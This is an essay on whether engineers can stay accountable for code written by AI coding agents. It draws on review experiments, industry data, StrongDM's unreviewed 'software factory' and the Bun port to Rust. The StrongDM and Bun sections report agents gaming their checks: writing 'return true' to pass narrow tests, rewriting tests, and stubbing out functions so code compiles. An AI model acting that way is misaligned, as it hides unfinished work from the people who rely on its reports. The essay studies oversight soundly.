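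People don't always correct a fault, even when they can. The Hyatt engineers had more than two years before the collapse to reconsider the decision to change the rods, which King Saud University's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse Communication Case Study* dates to January and February 1979. The architect specifically asked for a review of the atrium design, and the commission found that Gillum failed to carry it out. Software is much cheaper to change than steel, but someone still has to find a fault before they can fix it.

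It is also unclear whether responsible charge prevents disasters. The walkways fell even though Gillum had a licence and a seal. One disaster can't show how many others the rule prevented, but the rule's age and good sense aren't evidence that it prevented any. A software company that copies the rule would be adopting a plausible account of what a signer needs to know, without a measured safety benefit.

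The hardest objection to supervision throughout the work is that AI agents work too fast for it. Such supervision makes sense when a design develops over weeks and the engineer can look at it every few days. But an agent may make dozens of choices and finish in ten minutes while its user is reading email. Someone like Steinberger, with up to eight agents running, couldn't follow all of them even if he did nothing else.

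Responsible charge concerns decisions, as Washington's rule makes clear, and most of an agent's steps don't involve an important one. Someone who had decided what "inactive" meant before the agent deleted any accounts could have left the rest of the programming to the agent. That would take a few minutes and satisfy the spirit of the rule, provided that the person finds out there is an important decision to make.

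For riskier work, the rule would require the engineer to look for such decisions in the code, however long that takes. If the agents produce changes faster than the engineer can understand the decisions in them, the engineer must run fewer agents or leave some of the work unsigned.

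## Whether human review gives the reviewer enough knowledge

The fourth premise of the argument for undiminished accountability, unlike the rules on responsible charge, assumes that an expert can learn enough by reviewing only the finished change. Researchers can test this assumption by studying what people learn when they check work they didn't do.

### Supervising a machine that usually works

Industrial plants had this problem decades before coding agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is an influential paper about people who supervise automated processes. Designers may automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, yet they still rely on those operators to do whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and to check that the automatic system is working.

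People are bad at this kind of checking. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens. Managers can make them log the readings, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators don't watch equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. People who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone monitoring an automated plant gets no such preparation before having to take over suddenly.

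Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installed a machine because human judgement wasn't good enough, a human reviewer has no good basis for deciding which of the machine's decisions to accept. She calls the reviewer's job "an impossible task".

Code review is easier than Bainbridge's impossible task because a pull request waits until the reviewer is ready, and most software companies employ people who could have written the code themselves. Review gets closer to her task when someone has an agent write code that they couldn't have written, for instance in an unfamiliar language. Much of her description also fits ordinary reviewers, who see a long run of changes with nothing obviously wrong and didn't make the decisions in them.

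Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean deferring to an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence, and "complacency" to mean monitoring a machine less because it is usually reliable. Automation bias might lead a reviewer to believe an agent's mistaken explanation of a bug, and complacency might lead them not to open the code at all. Either can be reasonable. If an agent gets 19 changes in 20 right, then 19 careful reviews in 20 will find nothing, so it makes sense to save effort for the risky changes, but only if reviewers can tell which changes are risky.

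### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people notice that an agent's code needs a closer look. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some checked less when they were in a hurry or after the AI had done well, and several recognised a lapse only when the output turned out to be wrong.

In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks. An agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, ask the agent about it, and reopen the full requirements at any time. The code had to pass some automated checks before they handed it in, but the researchers warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

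The researchers had planted defects in some of the agent's code. Each participant met three conditions, once in each of two rounds:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round.

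Some defects were much harder to find than others. One program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code tested `next_start <= current_end` instead of `next_start < current_end`, so it merged a class ending at ten with another starting at ten. Only 1 of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed that. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is not a reliable estimate of the rate at which reviewers catch errors in general.

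People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the defect, and seeing their first-round results barely changed this. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. So a manager will learn little by asking a reviewer "Are you sure?", but might learn something by asking whether they checked this change more carefully than usual.

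Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped with the tasks they got wrong, because someone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it.

The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The advanced group is the most relevant because the fourth premise is about experts. It missed 6 of its 14 silent defects, but it had only seven people, who rated their own skill.

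Few people simply trusted the automated checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks:

| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
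| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a check aimed at the requirements | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

The most common failure was choosing a check that was unlikely to reveal the defect. In the billing task, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the total should have been zero, but a reviewer has to think of refunds to write that test. One participant who relied on the tests said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

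Visible failures may have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is consistent with complacency returning after a single success, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after the visible failure in a round than before it.

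It is hard to tell whether reviewers at work would do better or worse. The defects should have been easier to find in the experiment because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, each task involved only one function, and by the second round people knew that the checks could mislead them. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". But participants faced no consequences for missing a defect, and at least one said they put in less effort for that reason. Nobody reviewed a person's code, so the experiment can't show that people miss more in an agent's work than in a colleague's.

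Participants had the requirements, the code and a way to run it, so they could have discovered every defect. If the knowledge condition requires only that people could and should have known, many of them met it and might fairly take some blame for checking poorly. The results count more strongly against the fourth premise if the condition requires answerability, because that involves being able to explain correctly what the code did. Most people who missed the billing defect could have accepted responsibility for the code, but they would presumably have said, sincerely and wrongly, that it subtracted refunds.

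The reviewer of the members' discount, who hadn't seen the advertisement, was worse off than these participants, who at least had all the requirements.

### Reviewing compared with writing

Programmers also forget and misunderstand code they wrote themselves, so the question is whether reviewing an agent's code leaves them knowing less than writing it would. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their files directly, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarised its work. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

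The students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. Their average score was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which researchers conventionally call a large difference.

In the agent group, weaker programmers submitted code that was as accurate as stronger programmers' code, but they understood it less well. A manager therefore couldn't have told from the code which students could explain it. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task description into the prompt also tended to understand less, though this may partly reflect which students chose to work that way.

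The students answered the questions without looking at most of their code, whereas an engineer who has to explain a fault can open the file again. Balepur and colleagues therefore also had them add features with the code in front of them and only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because its code was already more complete. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent group did worse. All the students used GPT-4.1, an older model. A better agent would probably finish more of the game, but that wouldn't by itself improve anyone's understanding of the code.

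*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, a 2026 experiment, reports a similar result for memory. Straight after the task, 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. This is weaker evidence than the questions about how the game worked, because few engineers need to recite a line of code to be accountable for it.

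AI help may not improve a reviewer's understanding of code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about each piece of code, sometimes with AI help and sometimes without, and the help made no detectable difference to their scores. It did increase their mental workload, as measured by their reactions to a separate signal while they worked, which were 11.2% slower with AI. Participants didn't report finding the work any harder, however. Results might differ for much longer or more obscure programs.

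### Whether AI weakens the skills that review needs

Bainbridge expected automation to erode the skills people need when it fails. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have their skills. Many people who now review code written by AI agents likewise learned to program by hand.

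In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when they work with AI. They recruited 52 Python users, most with at least seven years of coding experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging, because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code.

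Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average scores were between 65% and 86% for the three patterns in which people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% for the other three. People who had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it scored highest. But only 26 people used AI, so some groups were very small. People also chose their own way of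 working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn from the start.

The experiment studied people acquiring skills over about half an hour with a chat assistant based on the older GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Some indirect evidence suggests that they practise them less. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they used AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, had less control over its design and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their own coding skills as "getting rusty".

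Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A software company could similarly have its reviewers write and debug some code without an agent, though this would leave them less time for reviewing.

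### When there is too much to review

A skilled reviewer also needs time for each change. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that once agents produce enough code, no individual can be responsible for approving it. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what a change does, why, and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum occurs when a decision takes effect although nobody has both authority and capacity.

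Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which agents produce changes that need approval, *G*, with the rate at which a person can properly check them, *H*. If *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand every change. As *G* rises above *H*, each change gets less time. When *G* passes a threshold, *τH*, the reviewer stops judging the changes and approves them because the automated checks have passed. The value of *τ* depends on the difficulty of the changes and the reviewer's skill and tools.

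Suppose a team's agents produce ten 600-line changes a day, and one engineer has to approve them all. The engineer can read and understand 400 lines an hour and has four hours a day to review.

- The agents produce 10 × 600 = 6,000 lines a day.
- The engineer can check 400 × 4 = 1,600 lines a day.
- *G*/*H* = 6,000 / 1,600 = 3.75.

Reading everything would take 15 hours a day. If the engineer divides the four hours equally, each change gets 24 minutes instead of the 90 it needs. To give each change 90 minutes, the company could assign at least four such engineers, or the agents could produce fewer than three changes a day. The real figures would vary a great deal, since 400 lines of repetitive page layout take less thought than 20 lines that set prices.

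Romanchuk and Bondar present no data and assume a threshold exists without estimating it. So the team can tell from the ratio of 3.75 that the engineer can't read everything, but not whether the engineer has stopped exercising judgement. They also say that the engineer can't keep checking some of the work once the threshold is passed. This seems wrong, because the engineer could read two or three changes properly and leave the rest. There would then be a vacuum only for the unread changes, and not even for those if the people who requested them understood them and had authority to approve them. Whoever decided to run that many agents with one reviewer can also be asked to defend that decision.

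Their argument is stronger as a warning against adding more automated checks, a common response to overload. They argue that this makes matters worse because people under pressure turn to whatever evidence is quickest to read, and a row of passed checks is quicker to read than code. Good checks can free a reviewer to concentrate on what the checks don't cover, but only if the reviewer knows what that is. Most people in the silent-defect experiment did look further, but many of them looked in the wrong place.

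### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed as output grew at a medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

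Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. In the main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, AI use is associated with 1.46 times as many pull requests. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

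| | Before the large rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks a lot like a fixed *H* with a rising *G*, although an approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The reviewer may have read it closely and found nothing to say, and the developer who used the agent may have read it before submitting it, which the company's records wouldn't show.

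Reviewers don't seem to have given AI's work less attention than other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI's were about as likely to get human review as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Human review became thinner mainly because there was much more to review.

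### What steady revert rates show

If human review had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more bad changes to get through as review declined. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly over the period. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project over the next 7 or 14 days. The share of pull requests merged was roughly stable too, but that is weak evidence of quality when the company has made approval easier.

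The revert figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated review may have caught much of what people used to catch, or people may have been catching little in many of the reviews they stopped doing.

The number of failures can grow even when the revert rate stays steady. If a company reverts 20 of the 1,000 changes it merges in one month and 40 of 2,000 in a later month, its revert rate is 2% both times, but customers meet twice as many faults serious enough to require a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of changes.

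A count of reverts also includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by withdrawing the change. The shop that overcharged its members would probably correct the discount rule and keep the rest of the change, so the mistake would never appear as a revert. If agents make repairs quicker, people have even less reason to withdraw a faulty change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than the number of new features, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They say their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain.

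Even if the code were perfect, it would still be unclear whether people were accountable for it. If automated reviewers caught every error that people used to catch, the company's customers would be no worse off, but fewer of its employees would have examined the code and be able to explain it. Because revert rates only measure whether changes stay in the program, they can't show whether anyone understood those changes when approving them.

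### How common unreviewed changes are

The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its review figures may be unusual. Studies of other projects disagree about how often people skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that merging without review was uncommon, and that the median project's rate was near zero for both agents' and people's changes. This second study calculated a rate for each project first so that a few huge projects would not dominate the result, and that method may explain some of the difference.

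*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI's code. Human comments per thousand lines also fell, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention to each line.

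Time to merge is a poor measure of how carefully people reviewed a change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, even though pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than human ones. The faster merging may be because agents get more of the well-defined tasks, which need less review.

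Projects that merge changes without review seem to choose which ones to skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that these projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of agents' reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was 8% to 14%, whatever the type. Reading the riskier changes first is a reasonable use of limited time, but tests can be riskier to skip than they look. Although customers never run them, reviewers rely on them when approving later changes. If an agent writes a billing test that leaves out refunds and nobody reads it, the test will pass every time the agent gets refunds wrong.

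## Answering for code that nobody has read

Overloaded reviewers read less code without anyone deciding that they should. A few experienced programmers have deliberately stopped reading their agents' code. They think a person who has good evidence of how a program behaves can answer for it without ever having read its code.

Robert C. Martin is the author of *Clean Code*, an influential book on writing readable programs. On 23 July 2026, he announced that he didn't read any of his agents' code, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. According to the post, which Seemann (2026) quotes in *Releasing AI-generated software*, Martin surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints" instead, including:

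- unit tests, which each check one small piece of the program
- Gherkin tests, which describe behaviour in structured English, such as "Given a member with a €100 basket, when the summer sale is on, then the total is €70"
- test coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests
- mutation testing, which puts deliberate faults into the code to see whether the tests catch them
- quality metrics and other quality-assurance procedures.

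Martin compared the code to a compiler's output, which he doesn't review either. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him as trusting a properly constrained AI "within limits". The constraints make the comparison with compilers closer. A Gherkin test can record the price the shop promised its members, so the agent doesn't have to guess it, but someone has to think of writing that test.

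His practice changed quickly. According to Goldsmith's *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (2026), he wrote on 19 August that controlling the agents was hard work that used all his engineering skills, even though he barely looked at the code. Within days he was describing a loop in which agents diagnosed faults in the running program, fixed them, audited the fixes and repaired whatever the audit found. By October, according to Seemann, he had "walked back" on his use of a harness, the programmers' word for the tests and tools around an agent. Giving up some of these constraints suggests that the July post described an experiment and not a settled method, though it doesn't mean he went back to reading the code.

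### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems. The team was founded in July 2025, and its rules forbid people to write or review code.

The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which can pass a narrow test without doing the job. An agent could also rewrite a test stored alongside the code so that the code would pass. So the team began using scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

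To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Drive. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, one of the team's founders, explained that the team checked the imitations against popular client libraries, the ready-made code programmers use to connect to the real services. This check was sensible because if an imitation repeated the program's mistakes about a service, the tests would miss them.

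Willison was surprised that the team was building security software this way, since its program managed users' permissions across several services. Satisfaction seems a poor measure of such software. If 99.5% of 10,000 runs are satisfactory, 50 are not, and the percentage is the same whether those 50 users saw a slow page or couldn't open their own files. A user who gains access to somebody else's files may still be satisfied. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents after release, so his account is better evidence that a team can work this way than that the results are good.

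Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) says the method inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does. That may be too strong, because StrongDM says people still define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. They could answer for leaving out a scenario, even though nobody could answer for a faulty line on the grounds of having read it.

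### Whether reading was ever good enough

Seemann, a programmer who writes about software engineering, first reacted to Martin's announcement by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then realised that reading had never been a reliable way to know. Code review is one of the more effective ways to catch bugs, but it misses some, and programmers who write tests first still forget cases. He concludes that a process run by language models only has to be better than the human one, not perfect, an argument also commonly made about self-driving cars. He says nothing inherent seems to rule out such a process, but he doesn't claim that one exists yet.

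Checks may work better on agents than on people. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports experiments with static analysis, in which a program looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The experimenter found that agents can deal with every warning, whereas people slack off.

Seemann's standard is a good answer to anyone who rejects unread code merely because some faults would get through. But a team that builds better checks can also keep reading the code, so its choice isn't only between the old process and unread code. Suppose a team's code used to start with 100 faults. Tests caught 70 and reviewers caught half of the remaining 30, so customers met 15. With stronger checks that catch 90 and no review, customers would meet 10. If reviewers also read the new code and still caught half of the remaining faults, customers would meet 5.

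In this example, not reading the code saves time but results in five more faults. That may be acceptable if the faults are misaligned buttons. But the improvement over the old process would disappear if the team used the time saved to release three times as much code.

The standard also covers only how many faults get through. Somebody still has to explain each fault, and Seemann treats liability for faults as a separate question.

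### What tests, mutation testing and proof establish

A test shows that the program gave the expected answer for the inputs somebody tried. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and the tests use orders of €20 and €80. An agent writes `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the code, so coverage is 100%, but a customer who spends exactly €50 is still charged for delivery.

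*Do you know how it should work?* quotes John Regehr, who helped build Csmith, a tool for finding compiler bugs, as calling test cases weak "even when there are a lot of them". He recommends looking harder for good oracles, which are ways for a program to detect a wrong result. Csmith, for example, used disagreement between compilers as its oracle.

Mutation testing checks how well tests catch faults. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as turning `>=` into `>`, and runs all the tests again. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the fault. If they all pass, they have missed it, and the changed version, called a mutant, is said to have survived. The tool then restores the code and tries another change.

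Suppose a tool makes 200 such changes and the tests catch 170, for a mutation score of 85%. Somebody should look at the 30 changes the tests missed, because some may be harmless. Changing a loop from "while the count is below 10" to "while the count is not 10" makes no difference if the count starts at 0 and rises by one. If 10 of the 30 are harmless in this way, the tests caught 170 of 190 real faults, or about 89%. Each of the other 20 alters the program's behaviour in a way that no test detects. The score is the same whether those 20 are scattered across the program or all in the code for refunds.

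Even a perfect score leaves a lot unknown. The deliberate faults are small slips, but an agent that has misunderstood a request may write tidy code that does the wrong thing throughout, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that the tests would catch 85% of an agent's mistakes. The tool can only alter existing code, so it would never reveal that nobody had written anything to update the printed labels. And if a test wrongly requires members to pay €80, it will fail whenever a mutant changes that price. The tool counts that failure as a success, so the shop could score 100% while overcharging every member.

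Mutation testing therefore measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. This is still useful to someone who doesn't read the code, because tests that check nothing catch no mutants and so get a low score. For someone with time to read only a little of the code, the parts where mutants survived are a good choice.

A formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. The shop could state that, during the sale, a member with a basket worth *b* pays 0.7*b*. If a proof tool confirms that the code always does this, no member can pay the wrong price because of that code. The agent's voucher rule would have failed this check. But if somebody had stated the requirement as "members get the larger discount", the tool would have proved the same wrong code correct.

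Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything around the code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this problem in zkVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. If the compiler mistranslates the program, the proof can be valid for a program that nobody meant to run.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust is the best-documented large example of people relying mainly on checks. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Bun was written mostly in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

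In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised agents that translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, and most of the figures on the port are his.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one instance wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults, having been told to assume the code was wrong. When Sumner told the agents to get everything to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. To prevent this, he changed the reviewing agents' instructions rather than correcting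 the code by hand.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The new program was supposed to do what the old one did, and the tests existed before the agents started work, so the agents' misunderstandings could not have shaped them. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

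Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since a test can be altered without being skipped or deleted. Knowing what share of the tests changed, and why, would help readers judge the strength of this evidence more than knowing the total number of checks.

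Sumner read the translation rules, watched the agents' output for problems, and confirmed that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions. He also compared a lot of the code side by side. Before merging, he made sure the tests were really running and tried several commands himself. The change added more than a million lines, so he can't have studied it all closely, but he read much more than Martin's or StrongDM's approach calls for.

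By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Two of them support opposite conclusions about the value of reading the code.

In one case, the Zig code recorded a file inside an assertion, a statement that checks a programmer's assumption. The Rust line looked nearly identical, but Rust removes that kind of assertion, and everything inside it, from the version that users get. The version that developers use for debugging worked, but in the users' version the file went unrecorded, and some web projects no longer updated correctly while people were working on them. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed this.

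The other fault was visible in the code. The translation used 64 where the Zig version had used a larger number, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase. The
smaller number reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

The team has since added fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. About 27,000 of roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers take over some of the compiler's memory checks. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports faults in the standard library's unsafe code that can cause memory errors even in programs with no unsafe code of their own.

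Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison checked his copy and found that it contained the version number of Bun 1.4.0, which was then unreleased. Prisma, which runs Bun in a hosting service, found that the Rust version behaved better than the old one under its conditions, but said people still needed to review the translated code and audit the unsafe parts.

The team announced the first stable release on 20 August in *Bun 1.4* (2026), six weeks after the date Sumner had first given. The team had added 1,517 tests from the separate Node.js project, which give some evidence from outside Bun. Sumner (2026) announced a later update in *Bun v1.4.3* on 10 October. It fixed 166 issues, but the announcement doesn't give the number that came from the port. Hacktron's *Node2Shell* traces one serious flaw to Google's Brotli library and lists affected Bun versions from long before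 the rewrite, so the port did not cause that flaw.

Bun's port to Rust was an unusually favourable case. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating it would take a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and money for the agents. Fowler also stresses the value of good tests, and describes a similar project in which a group copied the behaviour of a COBOL compiler in three days, producing 70,000 lines of Rust.

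Sumner can probably answer questions about much of the Rust code, because it closely follows code he already understood. That knowledge came from years of work on Bun, and it will become less useful as agents change the program. In a critical post, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Bun user Piirainen counts 15,800 commits from an automated account in one month and more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

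### Checks that share the agent's mistakes

The agents that ported Bun worked against existing tests. For a new feature, agents often write the tests too, which is why Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing "problematic". An agent that assumes discounts don't combine may write a test requiring members to pay €80. A second agent would have no reason to reject the test unless somebody had told it what the shop promised.

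Separate reviewing agents, like Sumner's, don't see the first agent's reasoning, so they are less likely to be swayed by it. But they can still misread an instruction in the same way the first agent did. StrongDM's hidden scenarios are a better defence against this, provided that a person who knows what customers expect decides what the scenarios require.

Missing requirements are harder to deal with. Seemann says the most common mistake in test-first programming is leaving out a test. As with the printed labels, reading the code might not reveal the omission.

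Reading the code does help when it contains a choice that nobody asked for. Someone who comes across `last_order` in the program that deletes inactive accounts might wonder whether the date of a customer's last order is the right way to judge inactivity. A test can't expose this choice unless somebody has already thought about customers who browse without buying.

According to the argument about the responsibility vacuum, piling up passed checks can also draw attention away from the code. People who have deliberately stopped reading the code need to examine the checks instead, which is difficult when there are thousands of test files. A manager who knows only that 60,000 tests passed can't answer for much more than that, while a programmer who has read and approved the main scenarios can say what they cover and what they leave out.

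### Reviewing as a skill

Some programmers complain that reviewing a model's code takes longer than writing it themselves. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, replies that they haven't put enough effort into learning to read other people's code, and that reviewing a model's code is a good way to practise.

Willison thinks neither review nor comprehensive tests can prove that code is right. Generated code usually looks excellent, with good names and convincing comments, which can give a reviewer false confidence. This is one reason he insists on trying code by hand.

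Martin and Willison both want evidence of how the code behaves, but Willison wants a person to gather some of it directly. Someone who places a trial order as a member may notice a wrong price, a confusing message or a missing label without planning to look for them, whereas an automated test checks only what its writer chose.

His advice dates from March 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. By February 2026, he was interested in how agents could prove that their code worked without his having to review every line. But the skill is still necessary, because somebody may have to read the code in a hurry after a failure. According to threedots.tech, the risk of an outage is too great to skip reading code for serious products, and 50,000 lines from an AI are much harder to review than 50,000 from a person. Its advice to keep code readable, because people are now the bottleneck, is good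 even for a team that reads code only when something breaks.

### Which work can go unread

For some work, an engineer who hasn't read the code can answer for the outcome adequately by explaining why the evidence seemed good enough and reading the faulty part after a failure. *The Software Dark Factory*, from Mechanical Orchard, a company that modernises old systems, says unread code is sound if people correctly specify what they want and how they will prove they got it. The company has an interest in saying so, but the conditions are reasonable. In a port, the old program largely meets both, because it shows what the new program should do and provides results to compare against. A file converter is similar if someone can convert the files back and compare them with the originals.

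People can also leave work with a vaguer specification unread if they will notice faults quickly and can undo the damage. Code that lays out a web page meets this condition, but the program that deletes inactive accounts doesn't.

In the case of the members' discount, if the person who knew about the advertisement had written a test for the €70 price, they could have answered for that price without reading the voucher rule. With only the agent's own tests, nobody had independent evidence that the price was right.

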